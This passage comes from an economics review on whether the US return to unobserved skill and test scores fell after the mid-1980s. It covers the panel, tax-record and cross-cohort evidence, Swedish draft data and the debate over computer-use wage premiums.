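To remove this effect, Lemieux divided workers into 20 groups by education and experience, measured the variance within each group in each period, and averaged the variances, weighting each group by its share of the workforce in 1973–1975. He also made a finer adjustment by reweighting individual workers. He pooled workers from 1973 with those from a later year and used age and education to estimate the probability, P, that each worker came from the later year. He then multiplied each later-year worker's weight by (1 − P)/P. If 50-year-old graduates are three times as common in the later sample, their P is 0.75,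 and the weight of each one in that sample is divided by three.

Between 1973–1975 and 2000–2002, the variance of men's wage residuals grew by 0.041. With the workforce's mix of education and age held at its 1973–1975 level, it grew by only 0.012. The figures for women were 0.047 and 0.012. Rising education accounted for most of the difference and ageing for the rest. Lemieux calculated that higher returns to unobserved skill explain at most a quarter of the growth in overall wage inequality over the three decades, and that these returns rose only in the 1980s.

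Lemieux also found a problem with the March survey, which Juhn and colleagues and many others had used. It does not record hourly workers' rates of pay, so economists have to divide their annual earnings by an estimate of their hours. This adds error to these workers' measured pay, and because their share of the workforce was growing, part of the apparent growth in residual inequality came from increasing measurement error. He instead used other supplements to the same survey that do record hourly rates.

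The size of the composition effect depends on the base year. Holding the workforce at its 2000–2002 make-up produces a larger rise in variance, because it gives more weight to graduates, among whom pay gaps did widen. Among men, the variance rose by more than 0.041 in four of the 20 groups: college graduates with up to 10, 11–20 and 21–30 years of experience, and men with postgraduate education who were early in their careers. It fell among men who had not finished high school. Lemieux's result is therefore strong evidence against a general rise in the reward to skill, but it does not rule out a rise among graduates.

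### Wider gaps at the top

Autor, Katz and Kearney also disputed Lemieux's conclusion in their 2008 reply to the sceptics, first released as the working paper *Trends in US wage inequality*. They found that the gap between high earners and middle earners had grown steadily since 1980, even after adjusting for changes in the workforce.

In a companion paper, Autor, Katz and Kearney found that changes in the workforce raised earnings inequality in the 1990s, but mainly in the lower half of the earnings distribution, where those changes partly hid a narrowing of pay gaps among similar workers. At the top, almost all of the growth in inequality came from wider pay gaps between education groups and among similar workers.

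These findings conflict less than they appear to. Lemieux found wider pay gaps among graduates, who are common among high earners. A composition effect can explain most of the growth in average residual variance without explaining what happened at the top of the pay distribution.

But neither side could tell whether wider pay gaps among similar workers came from a higher price of skill or from more varied skills. Lemieux assumed that workers with a given education and experience varied as much in skill in 2003 as in 1973. That is doubtful for college graduates, because a larger group of students may well include a wider range of ability, and the quality of colleges may have become more varied.

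### Following the same people

Surveys that sample different people each year cannot answer the question. Lochner and colleagues instead followed the same men over many years. If a man earns more than his education and experience would predict, some of the difference may be luck, such as a good bonus. The effect of such luck fades, so any extra pay he still gets many years later should mostly reflect lasting skill. If employers start paying less for skill, that extra pay shrinks.

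In symbols, their formula for residual log pay is w = μθ + ε, where μ is the return, θ skill and ε noise. They make two main assumptions:

- How much a man's skill grows this year is unrelated to his skill and luck six or more years ago. Skilled men may gain or lose skill, but on average they neither pull further ahead nor fall back.
- Luck fades within six years, and is unrelated to how skilled the man was six or more years earlier.

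The calculation uses covariances. A covariance is the average product of two quantities, each measured from its own mean, and it is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Under the assumptions, current luck has nothing to do with old pay, so

Cov(this year's w, old w) = this year's μ × Cov(this year's θ, old w).

The same equation holds for last year. Skill growth between the two years is also unrelated to old pay, so the covariance between skill and old pay is the same in both years. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing leaves only the return:

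Cov(change in w, old w) / Cov(last year's w, old w) = proportional change in μ.

Nobody has to observe skill or assume that its spread stayed constant.

### A falling return with a growing spread

An example with four invented workers shows how the return to skill can fall while pay gaps grow. Skill and log pay are measured as differences from the average, and luck doesn't affect pay. The return is 0.40 in 1980 and 1988, then falls 30% to 0.28 in 1990. Between 1988 and 1990, each worker gains or loses 1.5 units of skill, and skilled workers are as likely to gain as unskilled ones.

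| Worker | Skill, 1980 and 1988 | Pay, 1980 and 1988 | Skill, 1990 | Pay, 1990 | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.40 | +2.5 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| B | +1 | +0.40 | −0.5 | −0.14 | −0.54 |
| C | −1 | −0.40 | +0.5 | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| D | −1 | −0.40 | −2.5 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

The variance of pay rises from 0.16 to about 0.25. Juhn and colleagues' method would show a rising return, and reweighting would not change the result because all four workers have the same education and experience. But workers A and B, who each earned 0.40 above average in 1980, are on average only 0.28 above it in 1990. Dividing the covariance of the change in pay with 1980 pay (−0.048) by the covariance of 1988 pay with 1980 pay (0.16) gives −0.30, the true change in the return.

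Using old pay matters here because recent pay reflects recent luck. Suppose that skill and its return do not change, but last year luck added 0.2 to the pay of half the workers at each level of skill and took 0.2 from the other half. This year luck affects no one's pay, so the lucky workers' pay falls back and the unlucky workers' pay recovers. Comparing these changes with last year's pay would show a false 20% fall in the return to skill. Pay from 1980 is unrelated to last year's luck, so using it correctly shows a change of zero.

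### Might skilled workers simply have lost their lead?

The method can give the wrong answer if skilled workers' advantage in skill shrinks over time. If the return to skill had stayed at 0.40 but skilled workers had lost 30% of their lead, the estimate would be the same −30%. This could happen if, for example, the most skilled men's knowledge went out of date fastest.

Lochner and colleagues tested for this in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that tests older people's memory. Their sample was men aged 50 to 70 with 30 to 50 years of experience, who recalled lists of words every two years between 1996 and 2018. They asked whether the advantage of men who had scored well six or eight years earlier grew or shrank over the next two years. It grew by an estimated 1.8%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. When they included scores from two or four years earlier,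 the estimates were distinguishable from zero but still small.

The same tests contradict Lemieux's assumption. Among men with the same education, experience and race, the spread of memory scores changed over the period.

Still, word recall is a weak measure of a worker's productivity. Memory scores had a correlation of only about 0.07 with residual pay. The scores also start in 1996, after much of the estimated fall in the return had happened, so we cannot use them to tell whether skilled men were losing their lead in the late 1980s.

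The pay data provide a better check for those years. Lochner and colleagues re-estimated the model, allowing gains and losses of skill at work to fade over time, at a rate that could change. They found no sign that the resulting skill differences faded faster in the late 1980s and 1990s, and the estimated return to skill fell by about as much as in the original model. Faster fading is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, though this conclusion still depends on a model of how skill develops.

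### How far the return fell

Lochner and colleagues mainly used data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968. They used the hourly pay of 3,766 men from 1970 to 2012, with about 12 observations per man. Their "college" group includes every man with more than 12 years of schooling, so many men in that group had no degree.

The pattern is visible without the model. Lochner and colleagues sorted men into quarters by their residual pay in 1970, 1980 and 1990, then compared what each quarter earned 6 to 20 years later. Men who started high were still ahead, but the gaps between the quarters narrowed sharply in the late 1980s and 1990s. Over the same years, residual inequality in the whole sample grew modestly.

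The table shows the estimated two-year change in the return, averaged within each period. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Period | All men | Up to 12 years of schooling | More than 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1980 | −3.6% | −7.5% | −3.4% |
| 1981–1983 | −4.4% | +3.9% | −12.3%* |
| 1984–1986 | −4.6% | −3.5% | −3.0% |
| 1987–1989 | −8.1%* | −12.7%* | −2.8% |
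| 1990–1992 | −8.2%* | −6.2% | −9.7%* |
| 1993–1995 | −6.7% | −5.7% | −7.4% |
| 1996–2000 | −7.5%* | −8.7%* | −7.0%* |
| 2002–2006 | −3.9% | −4.3% | −4.1% |
| 2008–2012 | −5.0% | +1.1% | −6.5%* |

Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but together they imply that the return has fallen by about half since the mid-1980s. A second calculation, which uses more of the data on men with 21 to 40 years of experience, puts the fall at roughly 50% to 70%. Within its margins of error, the fall could be as small as 40% for men without college and 20% for men with some college.

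The second calculation also shows the return rising in the late 1970s and early 1980s, although the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have changed. Lochner and colleagues conclude that a rising return drove the growth in residual inequality in those years. Juhn and colleagues may therefore have been right about the years just before 1985. The mistake was to assume that the return rose whenever the spread of pay did.

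After 1985, residual inequality grew mainly because men's skills became more varied. Their skills changed by larger and less predictable amounts as they worked, while differences in skill at the start of their careers did not grow and, if anything, shrank. Among men with more than 12 years of schooling, noise in pay also grew in the late 1980s and 1990s.

### Firms and occupations

Some firms pay all their workers more than other firms do, so the gaps could have narrowed because men moved between firms. Lochner and colleagues repeated the analysis for men who stayed in the same job, about two thirds of the sample, and found a similar narrowing.

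They then compared men who stayed in cognitive occupations, routine occupations, and occupations that require strong social skills. The return fell by similar amounts in all three. But 59% of the observations in cognitive occupations are also in social ones, so the similarity between those two is less informative than it looks.

Pay in routine occupations also fell relative to pay in cognitive ones among men with the same education and experience. Lochner and colleagues attribute this partly to pay for a given level of skill growing more slowly in routine jobs, and partly to a change in which men held those jobs. The average unobserved skill of men in routine jobs fell by about 20 log points, while in cognitive jobs it hardly changed. The fall in average routine pay therefore overstates the loss to a given worker.

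The estimates average the returns to all the skills that employers reward. If two unrelated skills contribute equally to pay differences, and the return to one falls by 60% while the return to the other stays the same, the method would show a fall of 30%. It gives more weight to skills that have a high return and are strongly related to pay, so it could miss a rising return to a skill that used to matter little. The similar results across occupations make this less likely, because social jobs and routine jobs presumably reward different skills.

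### The check against tax records

Men may misreport their pay in surveys, so Lochner and colleagues repeated the analysis with W-2 forms, on which employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax authorities. They took the workers' education and occupations from a separate survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation. The sample is white men born in the United States, and the main estimates use those with 32 to 40 years of experience.

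In the tax records, too, early gaps in pay shrank in the late 1980s and 1990s, and the estimated fall in the return to skill was very similar to the one in the Panel Study. The two sources are unlikely to share the same errors, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. But the tax records do not include hours of work, so they cannot fully separate hourly pay from hours worked.

The results differed more by occupation. Among men who stayed in routine occupations, the return fell by about 4.9% a year in 1991–1999 and 3.7% a year in 2002–2011. Among those who stayed in cognitive occupations, it fell by 1.3% a year in the first period and rose by 0.9% a year in the second, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of occupation could also be due to chance, though in the later period it was close to statistically significant.

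### The same workers a year apart

Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez (2015), in *Changes in the Return to Skills and the Variance of Unobserved Ability*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method and a much larger survey, the Current Population Survey, which records many people's pay twice, a year apart. They matched these records for men aged 25 to 64 from 1982 to 2012.

They assumed that over a single year, the spread of skill does not change among people who work in both years. Any change in the variance of these people's residual pay must then come from the return:

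change in log return = ½ × log(variance this year / variance last year).

If the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.19 for the same group of men, the return to skill has fallen by about 2.5%. The variance among all workers can rise at the same time if the workers who enter have more varied skills than those who leave.

Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez found that the return to skill rose throughout the period when they made the traditional assumption that the spread of skill within a group never changes. Under their own assumption, the return fell in the 1980s and early 1990s, recovered somewhat until about 2002, and then stayed fairly stable. The choice of workers does not explain the difference, because they still found a rise when they applied the traditional method to only the men they had matched.

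Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez agree with Lochner and colleagues that skills became more varied, but explain it differently. Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez assume that differences within a matched group don't grow, so in their main results the extra variety comes from who enters and leaves work. Lochner and colleagues find that it comes from what happens during careers. If Lochner and colleagues are right, the one-year method counts some of the growing variety in skills as a higher return to skill, and so understates the fall in that return.

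Results for graduates differ more. Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez find that the return to skill among men with degrees fell in the 1980s but rose in the 1990s. They do not trust the fall, because until 1988 the survey recorded all weekly pay above $999 as $999. By then, more than 30% of older graduates had reached that limit, which hid much of the difference in their pay. They think the later rise was real because the limit was much higher from 1989.

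This rise conflicts with Lochner and colleagues' estimates for the 1990s, though their college group also includes many men without degrees. The return may have fallen among men with some college and risen among those who graduated. Lemieux's figures fit this possibility, because the variance of pay grew markedly among male college graduates but not among most other men.

Cortés and Hidalgo-Pérez also tried allowing people's skills to diverge from one year to the next, but the results then depended on their assumptions about these changes. When they assumed that the size of the changes depends on age but not education, the estimated return rose through the 1990s and early 2000s. When they assumed that it depends on education but not age, the estimated return rose in the 1980s and then fell sharply. They concluded that the evidence does not robustly support a rising return, which is a weaker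 claim than saying that the return fell.

The case for a fall therefore rests mainly on Lochner and colleagues, whose longer records let them estimate how skills diverged instead of assuming it. Their evidence is good for American men as a whole from about 1985 to 2000, but it is weaker for men with degrees and doesn't cover women.

### Why the American fall does not match the British one

The fall in the return to skill while the college premium was rising seems to fit Ichino and colleagues' account in outline, but not well in detail. In Britain, lifetime earnings clearly converged among graduates but not among non-graduates, whereas in the United States the return to skill fell at least as much among men without college as among men with it.

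Part of the mismatch may come from different definitions of a non-graduate. The British study includes only people with the qualifications to apply to university, while the American group includes men who never finished high school. Computers might have helped less skilled machine operators or warehouse staff, who would rarely appear in the British sample. No one has tested this by applying the same definitions in both countries.

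The results by occupation also fit poorly with the idea that computers make up for a lack of ability. Ichino and colleagues expect that effect to be strongest in cognitive and non-routine jobs. In the Panel Study, however, the return fell about equally in cognitive and routine jobs, and in the tax records it fell more in routine ones. Lochner and colleagues suggest that the larger fall in routine jobs could reflect the automation of routine tasks, which would fit the task view better.

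### What else could lower the return

A fall in the return to unobserved skill is not in itself evidence about computers. None of these studies measures who used a computer, and Lochner and colleagues do not try to explain the fall. Its timing is consistent with the spread of personal computers in the 1980s and early 1990s, but the return stabilised, or fell more slowly, after 2000, when the internet was still spreading through workplaces. American jobs also changed in many other ways between 1985 and 2000.

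Lochner and colleagues suggest some reasons why skills may have become more volatile. New technology may keep creating tasks and eliminating others, so that a worker's most valuable skill can become obsolete in mid-career while someone else's becomes valuable. In some models, this turbulence also lowers the return to skill. If abler workers learn new tasks faster, as Galor and Moav assumed, rapid change would also widen differences in skill. These explanations involve technology, but they do not require computers to help less able workers more.

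Employers may also have changed how they judge workers. They cannot observe skill perfectly, so pay differences that look like differences in skill may reflect employers' opinions of workers' skill. If firms became better at identifying their most productive staff, pay would vary more even if workers' actual skills had not changed.

Unobserved skill is also much broader than cognitive ability. It includes diligence, tact and knowledge of a particular trade, and it can change from year to year. A programmer whose specialist language goes out of use loses some of this skill without becoming worse at reasoning. The return to unobserved skill could therefore have fallen while the return to cognitive ability rose, and only studies that tested people's ability directly can show whether this happened.

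## Did employers come to pay less for high test scores?

High test scores came to matter more for young Americans' pay between 1978 and 1986, and less between the late 1980s and the 2000s. Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995) found the increase in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*. They used national surveys of high school seniors in the classes of 1972 and 1980 to compare how strongly basic cognitive skills in the last year of school predicted wages at age 24. The link was stronger in the later class for both men and women. It also grew both for those who went to college and for those who did not, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's summary of the study, *Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (1995). The best-known account of computers and pay predicts this increase.

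Among women, the growing reward for cognitive skills accounted for all of the increase in the pay premium for education after high school. If women with stronger cognitive skills are more likely to go to college, the college premium rises when employers pay more for those skills, even when college itself adds no more to pay than before.

Murnane and colleagues also found that test scores affected wages much less two years after graduation than six years after. This casts doubt on Ichino and colleagues' British estimates, which assume that abler people have the same percentage wage advantage at every age.

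### Age or year?

Most other studies of the period followed one group of people born within a few years of each other. Cawley, Heckman and Vytlacil (2000), in *Understanding the Role of Cognitive Ability in Accounting for the Recent Rise*, showed that such data cannot separate the effects of aging from those of a changing economy. Suppose a high score adds 10% to the pay of people born in 1960 when they are 20, and 20% when they are 30. Employers may have paid more for ability in 1990 than in 1980, or they may always pay more for it at 30 than at 20. Telling which is true would require data on people who were already 30 in 1980, and these studies had none. Murnane and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two classes at the same age.

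The data are also missing some combinations of education and ability, because few people with low test scores have degrees and few with high scores leave school early. Researchers had filled these gaps by assuming that pay rises with ability in a straight line. Cawley and colleagues tested and rejected that assumption. Without it, they found little evidence that the return to education had risen mainly among the most able, which counts against the view that computers chiefly helped the most able graduates.

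### A fall from one generation to the next

The evidence that employers came to pay less for high scores comes from the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which followed Americans born in 1957–1964 and in 1980–1984. Both groups took the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which covers maths and reading, the first mostly in 1980 and the second mostly in 1997. In *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, Castex and Dechter (2014) found that scores had a 30% to 50% larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s, a fall of 23% to 33%. They also found that education raised wages more in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

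Two later studies used the same surveys. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) compared full-time workers aged 25 to 33. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* (Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa, 2024) compared white men and white women aged 25 to 39. The table shows how much extra pay, in log points, went with a higher score. One standard deviation is roughly 26 to 30 points on the 2024 study's scale.

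| | Born 1957–1964 | Born 1980–1984 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deming, one standard deviation | 20.3 | 15.1 | −26% |
| The same, with equal schooling | 12.9 | 6.8 | −47% |
| Hellerstein and colleagues, white men, 10 points | 6.8 | 4.6 | −32% |
| The same, with equal schooling | 4.0 | 1.6 | −60% |
| Hellerstein and colleagues, white women, 10 points | 8.3 | 7.9 | −5% |
| The same, with equal schooling | 4.4 | 3.2 | −28% |

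The fall is much steeper among people with equal schooling. High scorers usually stay in education longer, so an estimate that ignores schooling includes the pay that the extra education brings. Subtracting the equal-schooling estimate from it shows that this part rose from 2.7 log points per 10 points of score in the older group to 3.0 in the younger one for white men, and from 3.9 to 4.7 for white women. High scores therefore came to add slightly more to pay through extra schooling and much less among people with the same schooling. The evidence is weaker for women, since even the fall with equal schooling is only marginally significant. Ichino and colleagues describe a similar combination of changes in Britain.

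Lochner and colleagues conclude from estimates by Castex and Dechter and by Deming that the return to maths and reading skills fell by about half over 20 years. That matches Deming's figures for people with equal schooling. Lochner and colleagues also followed the same men's pay over time and found a close to equal fall in the return to unobserved skill.

Catherine Weinberger found the opposite in a 2014 American study cited by Hellerstein and colleagues. She compared high school seniors from 1972 and 1992 seven years after they graduated, and found that the pay advantage of high maths scores was larger in the later group. Hellerstein and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and tests may explain the conflict. The dates may also matter, because Weinberger's comparison runs from about 1979 to 1999. It starts before most of the rise that Murnane and colleagues found and ends before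 the 2000s. If the reward for scores peaked in the late 1980s, it could still have been higher in 1999 than in 1979.

### What an old test score measures

All these studies relate adults' pay to tests they took as teenagers. Lochner and colleagues work out what such a comparison recovers. If one unit of skill adds one point to the score, then

estimated effect of the score = return × skill dynamics × test reliability.

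The return is that of the year when the survey records pay, and the other two terms are

skill dynamics = 1 + Cov(growth in skill since the test, skill at the test) / Var(skill at the test),

test reliability = Var(skill at the test) / [Var(skill at the test) + Var(error in the score)].

Skill dynamics is above one if people who were ahead as teenagers pull further ahead, and below one if the others catch up. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill rather than luck on the day of the test.

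Suppose the return to ability is 20 log points and the test's reliability is 0.8 in both generations. In the older generation, abler teenagers' lead grows by a quarter before they turn 30, so the estimated return is 20 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 20. In the younger generation, the lead stays the same, so the estimate is 20 × 1 × 0.8 = 16. A researcher would report that the return to ability fell by 20%, even though employers pay as much for ability as before.

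The younger American generation worked more during high school and college than the older one and took longer to finish degrees. Between the ages of 17 and 26, they also gained 23% more experience in management jobs and 54% more in professional jobs, with especially large increases among high scorers. If people learn more in these jobs than in others, high scorers' lead should have grown more in the younger generation, and the true fall in the return to test scores would be larger than estimated. Slower progress through college has the opposite effect, because it leaves some high scorers with less experience after graduation when the survey records their pay.

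The two groups' scores may not be equally reliable because the test changed. The older group took it on paper at ages 15 to 23, and the younger group took it at ages 12 to 18 on a computer that chose questions to suit each person. Joseph Altonji, Prashant Bharadwaj and Fabian Lange put the two sets of scores on a common scale, but that does not make a test at 13 as good a guide to adult skill as a test at 20.

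Still, the test's reliability would have to drop by about a quarter, for example from 0.90 to 0.67, to cut Deming's estimate from 20.3 to 15.1 alone. That is a large drop between two versions of an established test. A smaller loss of reliability could explain more of the fall among people with equal schooling, because schooling then picks up some of the ability that the test misses.

### Did pay change, or the spread of scores?

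Hellerstein and colleagues argue that the fall among white men came from a change in how their scores were distributed. The average hardly moved, but more men had very low scores. The score at the 1st percentile dropped from 104 to 94, and at the 5th from 118 to 113.

This can matter because the studies fit a straight line to pay and scores. The slope of the line is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring scores, and the weights depend only on how many people have each score:

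weight at score h = F × (1 − F) × (average score above h − average score up to h) / variance of scores,

where F is the share of people who score h or less, and each weight also counts in proportion to the distance to the next score.

Suppose workers score 0, 1 or 2 on a test. Those who score 0 or 1 earn the same, and those who score 2 earn 20 log points more. The table shows ten workers from each of two generations, and both groups have the same average score.

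| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Fitted gain in pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 13.7 |
| Younger generation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11.5 |

Pay at each score is the same in both generations, but the fitted reward for a higher score falls by 16% because the weight on the step from 0 to 1, where pay is flat, rises from 0.32 to 0.43.

Hellerstein and colleagues reweighted the younger white men's pay at each score to match the distribution of the older men's scores. This raised the younger men's estimated pay gain per 10 points from 4.6 to 6.9 log points, almost the same as the older men's 6.8. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of a falling return for white men once the distribution of scores is held fixed. For women, the same step makes the fall larger, with the estimated gain dropping from 8.3 to 7.0 log points rather than to 7.9.

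The result for men is weaker evidence against the earlier studies than it seems. Hellerstein and colleagues report that pay rose with scores in nearly a straight line among the older men, and the weights don't affect the slope of a straight line. If they had applied the younger men's weights to the older men's pay, the estimate should have stayed close to 6.8, and nearly all of the drop to 4.6 would have counted as a change in pay. The relationship between pay and scores did change, since pay among the younger men was roughly flat between scores of about 110 and 140 (approximately the 5th to the 20th percentile) and again around the median.

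The size of the correction is also uncertain. The survey has 1,584 younger white men spread over more than 100 possible scores, so each slope between neighbouring scores depends on very few people. Hellerstein and colleagues give the corrected figure without a standard error. They apply the correction to the estimate that includes the benefits of extra schooling, so the correction does not explain the steeper fall, from 4.0 to 1.6, among men with equal schooling.

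The flat stretch could come from bad measurement. Hellerstein and colleagues note that errors in the younger group's scores look oddly large among low scorers, which would make any link between low scores and pay harder to detect. But they argue that the same errors should have affected women, whose results look different. They also found a similar shift in maths scores in two other national surveys, though without the growing number of very low scores. The similar shift makes it more likely that skills really changed, but it cannot show that the test measured low scorers accurately.

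### Fast change or borrowed ability

Castex and Dechter attribute the fall to slower technological progress. They argue that ability raises wages most when technology is changing fast, as in Galor and Moav's theory, and that technology changed faster in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

This differs from Ichino and colleagues' claim that computers make up for a lack of ability. If abler people lead because they master new programs faster, their lead shrinks when new programs stop arriving and grows again with the next one. If Ichino and colleagues are right, the gap stays narrow as long as people use the programs, and better programs narrow it further.

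The data on the two American generations are not enough to choose between these explanations, because they allow only one comparison, between a time of fast technological change with few computers and a time of slower change with many. The yearly estimates from Lochner and colleagues are more informative, because they show much of the fall happening in the late 1980s and 1990s. That is early for Castex and Dechter's explanation if, as Robert Gordon argued in 2012, innovation slowed markedly only in the early 2000s. But these estimates cover all unobserved skill, not just what the tests measure.

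### Working with others

Deming suggests that employers came to value social skill. In his model, a job consists of many tasks, and workers can "trade tasks" so that each does more of what they are relatively good at. Suppose two consultants must each produce a report. The first needs two hours for the analysis and four for the slides, while the second needs four for the analysis and two for the slides. Working alone, each spends six hours. If the first does both analyses and the second does both sets of slides, each spends four hours, but they also have to explain to each other what they want. If that takes each of them an hour, they still save an hour each, and if it takes two hours, they save nothing. In this model, social skill is whatever reduces the time and effort needed to trade tasks.

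When both consultants are equally good at everything, they have no reason to trade. The model captures this with

share of tasks not traded = −log(S)/θ,

where S is the fraction of a task's value that survives the exchange, and θ measures how much the two workers' relative productivity varies from task to task. With S at two thirds and θ at 1, each worker keeps 41% of tasks that a perfectly smooth exchange would have divided between them. If θ doubles, the share falls to 20%. Deming argues that computers raised θ by taking over predictable work and leaving jobs more varied, which made social skill more valuable. The model does not predict that cognitive skill should pay less, so it explains only half of what he found.

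Between the two generations, the extra pay associated with one more standard deviation of social skill rose from 2.0% to 3.7%. The associated increase in the chance of having a full-time job grew more, from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that the return to social skill grew mostly among college-educated workers. So even if reasoning ability came to matter less among graduates, pay differences between them need not have shrunk.

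The two surveys measured social skill differently. The older group rated how outgoing they were in 1981 and how outgoing they had been at age six. The younger group answered two questions from a standard test of extroversion. Deming scaled both measures to have the same spread, but Lochner and colleagues point out that this does not make them equally good measures of social skill.

Under their formula, the estimate from a measure scaled in this way varies with the square root of the measure's reliability, provided the true spread of social skill is the same in both groups. Ignoring the other variables in the comparison, the newer questions would have to be about 3.4 times as reliable as the old ones to produce the whole rise in the pay estimate from 2.0% to 3.7%. That seems unlikely, but better questions could account for part of the rise, because a memory of being shy at six is a poor measure.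 So could chance, since the increase of 1.7 points has a standard error of 0.8.

Data on occupations support Deming's conclusion without relying on these questions. From 1980 to 2012, the share of American jobs that require a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points. Real hourly pay rose by about 26% in jobs that need both maths and social skill, but by 6% in jobs that need maths and little social skill.

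### Sweden's draft records

Sweden has better data for this question. Nearly every man born there between 1951 and 1975 took the same kinds of test at 18 or 19, when the military assessed him for service. The cognitive test covered reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man for 25 minutes and scored his noncognitive skill, including how well he worked with others, persevered and coped with stress.

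*The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) linked these scores to men's wages from 1992 to 2013. The return to noncognitive skill roughly doubled, while the return to cognitive skill was fairly stable, falling modestly in the 2000s. In a 2018 working-paper version, the extra private-sector pay for one standard deviation of noncognitive skill rose from about 7% to 14%.

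The Swedish results are less open to the objections against the American ones. Edin and colleagues checked whether the tests had become more or less accurate by using brothers' scores as a second measure of each man's skills, and their conclusions did not change. They compared men at the same ages, 38 to 42, when careers are more settled than at 25 to 33. They also checked men aged 33 to 37 and 43 to 47, who were born in different years, and found that the return to cognitive skill stagnated in all three age groups in the 2000s. This suggests that the cause was a change in the labour market rather than differences between generations. A possible problem remains, because the men's skills may have changed in the two decades between the tests and the wages.

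Edin and colleagues also tested an explanation they attribute to Castex and Dechter, that the American fall happened because ability and schooling became much more closely linked. If so, employers could infer more about a person's ability from a degree, and a high score would add less information. In Sweden, the correlation between cognitive skill and years of schooling barely changed, from 0.51 in 1995 to 0.52 in 2010. A closer link could therefore help explain why scores lost more value in the United States, but it cannot explain the Swedish decline after 2000.

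In Sweden, the return to cognitive skill rose in the late 1990s, while firms were investing heavily in new technology, and fell after 2000. This timing fits Castex and Dechter's explanation better than the American estimates do, but it fits Beaudry, Green and Sand's account of a boom in demand for cognitive work just as well. It fits less well with the idea that computers steadily replaced ability, because the return should then have fallen in the 1990s too. But the main Swedish series does not hold education constant, and in the American data the fall was steepest among people with equal schooling. A rising return to education could hide a similar fall in Sweden.

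Edin and colleagues find that investment in information technology and offshoring raised the return to noncognitive skill relative to cognitive skill. That would be true whether computers had made reasoning ability less valuable or had made teamwork more valuable and left the reward for reasoning unchanged.

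## Did computers cause the changes?

Between 1984 and 1989, the share of American workers who used a computer on the job rose from 25% to 37%, and the pay gap between college and high school graduates widened. Over the same years, unions lost members, inflation eroded the minimum wage and the supply of college graduates grew slowly. Anything that rose or fell steadily in the 1980s tracks the pay gap closely, so one country's history cannot show which of these changes mattered. Sceptics who argue from timing, as Card and DiNardo did, face the same difficulty, because computers may take years to affect pay.

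Comparing industries gives many cases to study instead of one. But firms choose when to buy computers, and the industries that computerised fastest were already shifting towards employing graduates in the 1960s. A convincing test needs some workers or firms to get computers for a reason unrelated to how their pay would otherwise have changed.

### The pay of people who use computers

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared Americans who used a computer at work with those who did not, and estimated that computers raised users' pay by 10% to 15%. The 1991 working-paper version uses two government surveys of about 13,000 workers each. In 1989, computer users earned 38% more an hour than non-users. The gap was 21% among people with the same education, experience, sex and other recorded traits, and 11% among those who also worked in the same narrowly defined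 occupation and industry.

If computers did raise pay by this much, they also widened the gap between education groups, because graduates used them more. In 1984 college graduates were 22 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to use a computer at work, and the premium for using one was 17.0 log points. Computer use therefore added about 0.22 × 17.0 = 3.7 log points to graduates' pay advantage. By 1989 the difference in use was 29 points and the premium was 18.8 log points, so computer use added about 5.5. The increase of 1.7 log points is about two fifths of the growth in the reward for four years of schooling over those five years. Krueger put the share at between a third and a half, depending on whether the premium for computer use could differ by education.

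Employers may give computers to people who would have earned more anyway, and Krueger tested for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at home earned 7 log points more than those who used none, compared with 18 for those who used one only at work, so employers did not seem to be paying for an interest in computers. The premium also held up as computers spread to more ordinary workers, when it should have fallen if it had only reflected the skill of the first users. This second argument holds only if the pay for such skill stayed the same. If employers came to pay more for unobserved skill in the 1980s, as several studies suggest, the premium could have held up even if using a computer did nothing to raise pay.

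Krueger also had data on 4,684 young people whose education ended with high school. Those who had used a computer at work earned about 11 log points more, and controlling for test scores, grades and parents' education hardly changed this premium. This check is weaker than it seems, because people with higher scores in this group earned slightly less, so controlling for scores could not have shrunk the premium. They were also only about 20 to 22 years old, an age at which scores do little to predict later pay.

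### Pencils

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the comparison with three large German surveys conducted between 1979 and 1992. They found a computer premium very similar to the American one, but also large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work, and for people who worked sitting down. Giving workers pencils is unlikely to raise their pay. People who write or sit at work mostly have office jobs, which pay more for reasons that the surveys record badly. The computer premium could exist for the same reasons.

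*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* did not prove that the whole premium was false, although many economists took it that way. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) used the next round of the same German survey, which covered more than 30,000 people in 1998 and 1999. The pencil premium had disappeared, but computer users still earned about 15% more than non-users who worked with the same other tools. Spitz-Oener's tentative explanation is that computer users had moved towards analysing problems and dealing with people since 1979, while pencil users had not.

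That supports Krueger's claim less than it might appear to. By 1998, 57% of West German employees used a computer, so the computer may simply have replaced the pencil as the mark of a well-paid desk job. In the same data, people who worked sitting down still earned a premium, though sitting involved no new technology. Accounting for the tasks people did cut the computer premium by a further 30%. That drop is consistent with computers moving people into better work, but also with people in better work being the ones who got computers.

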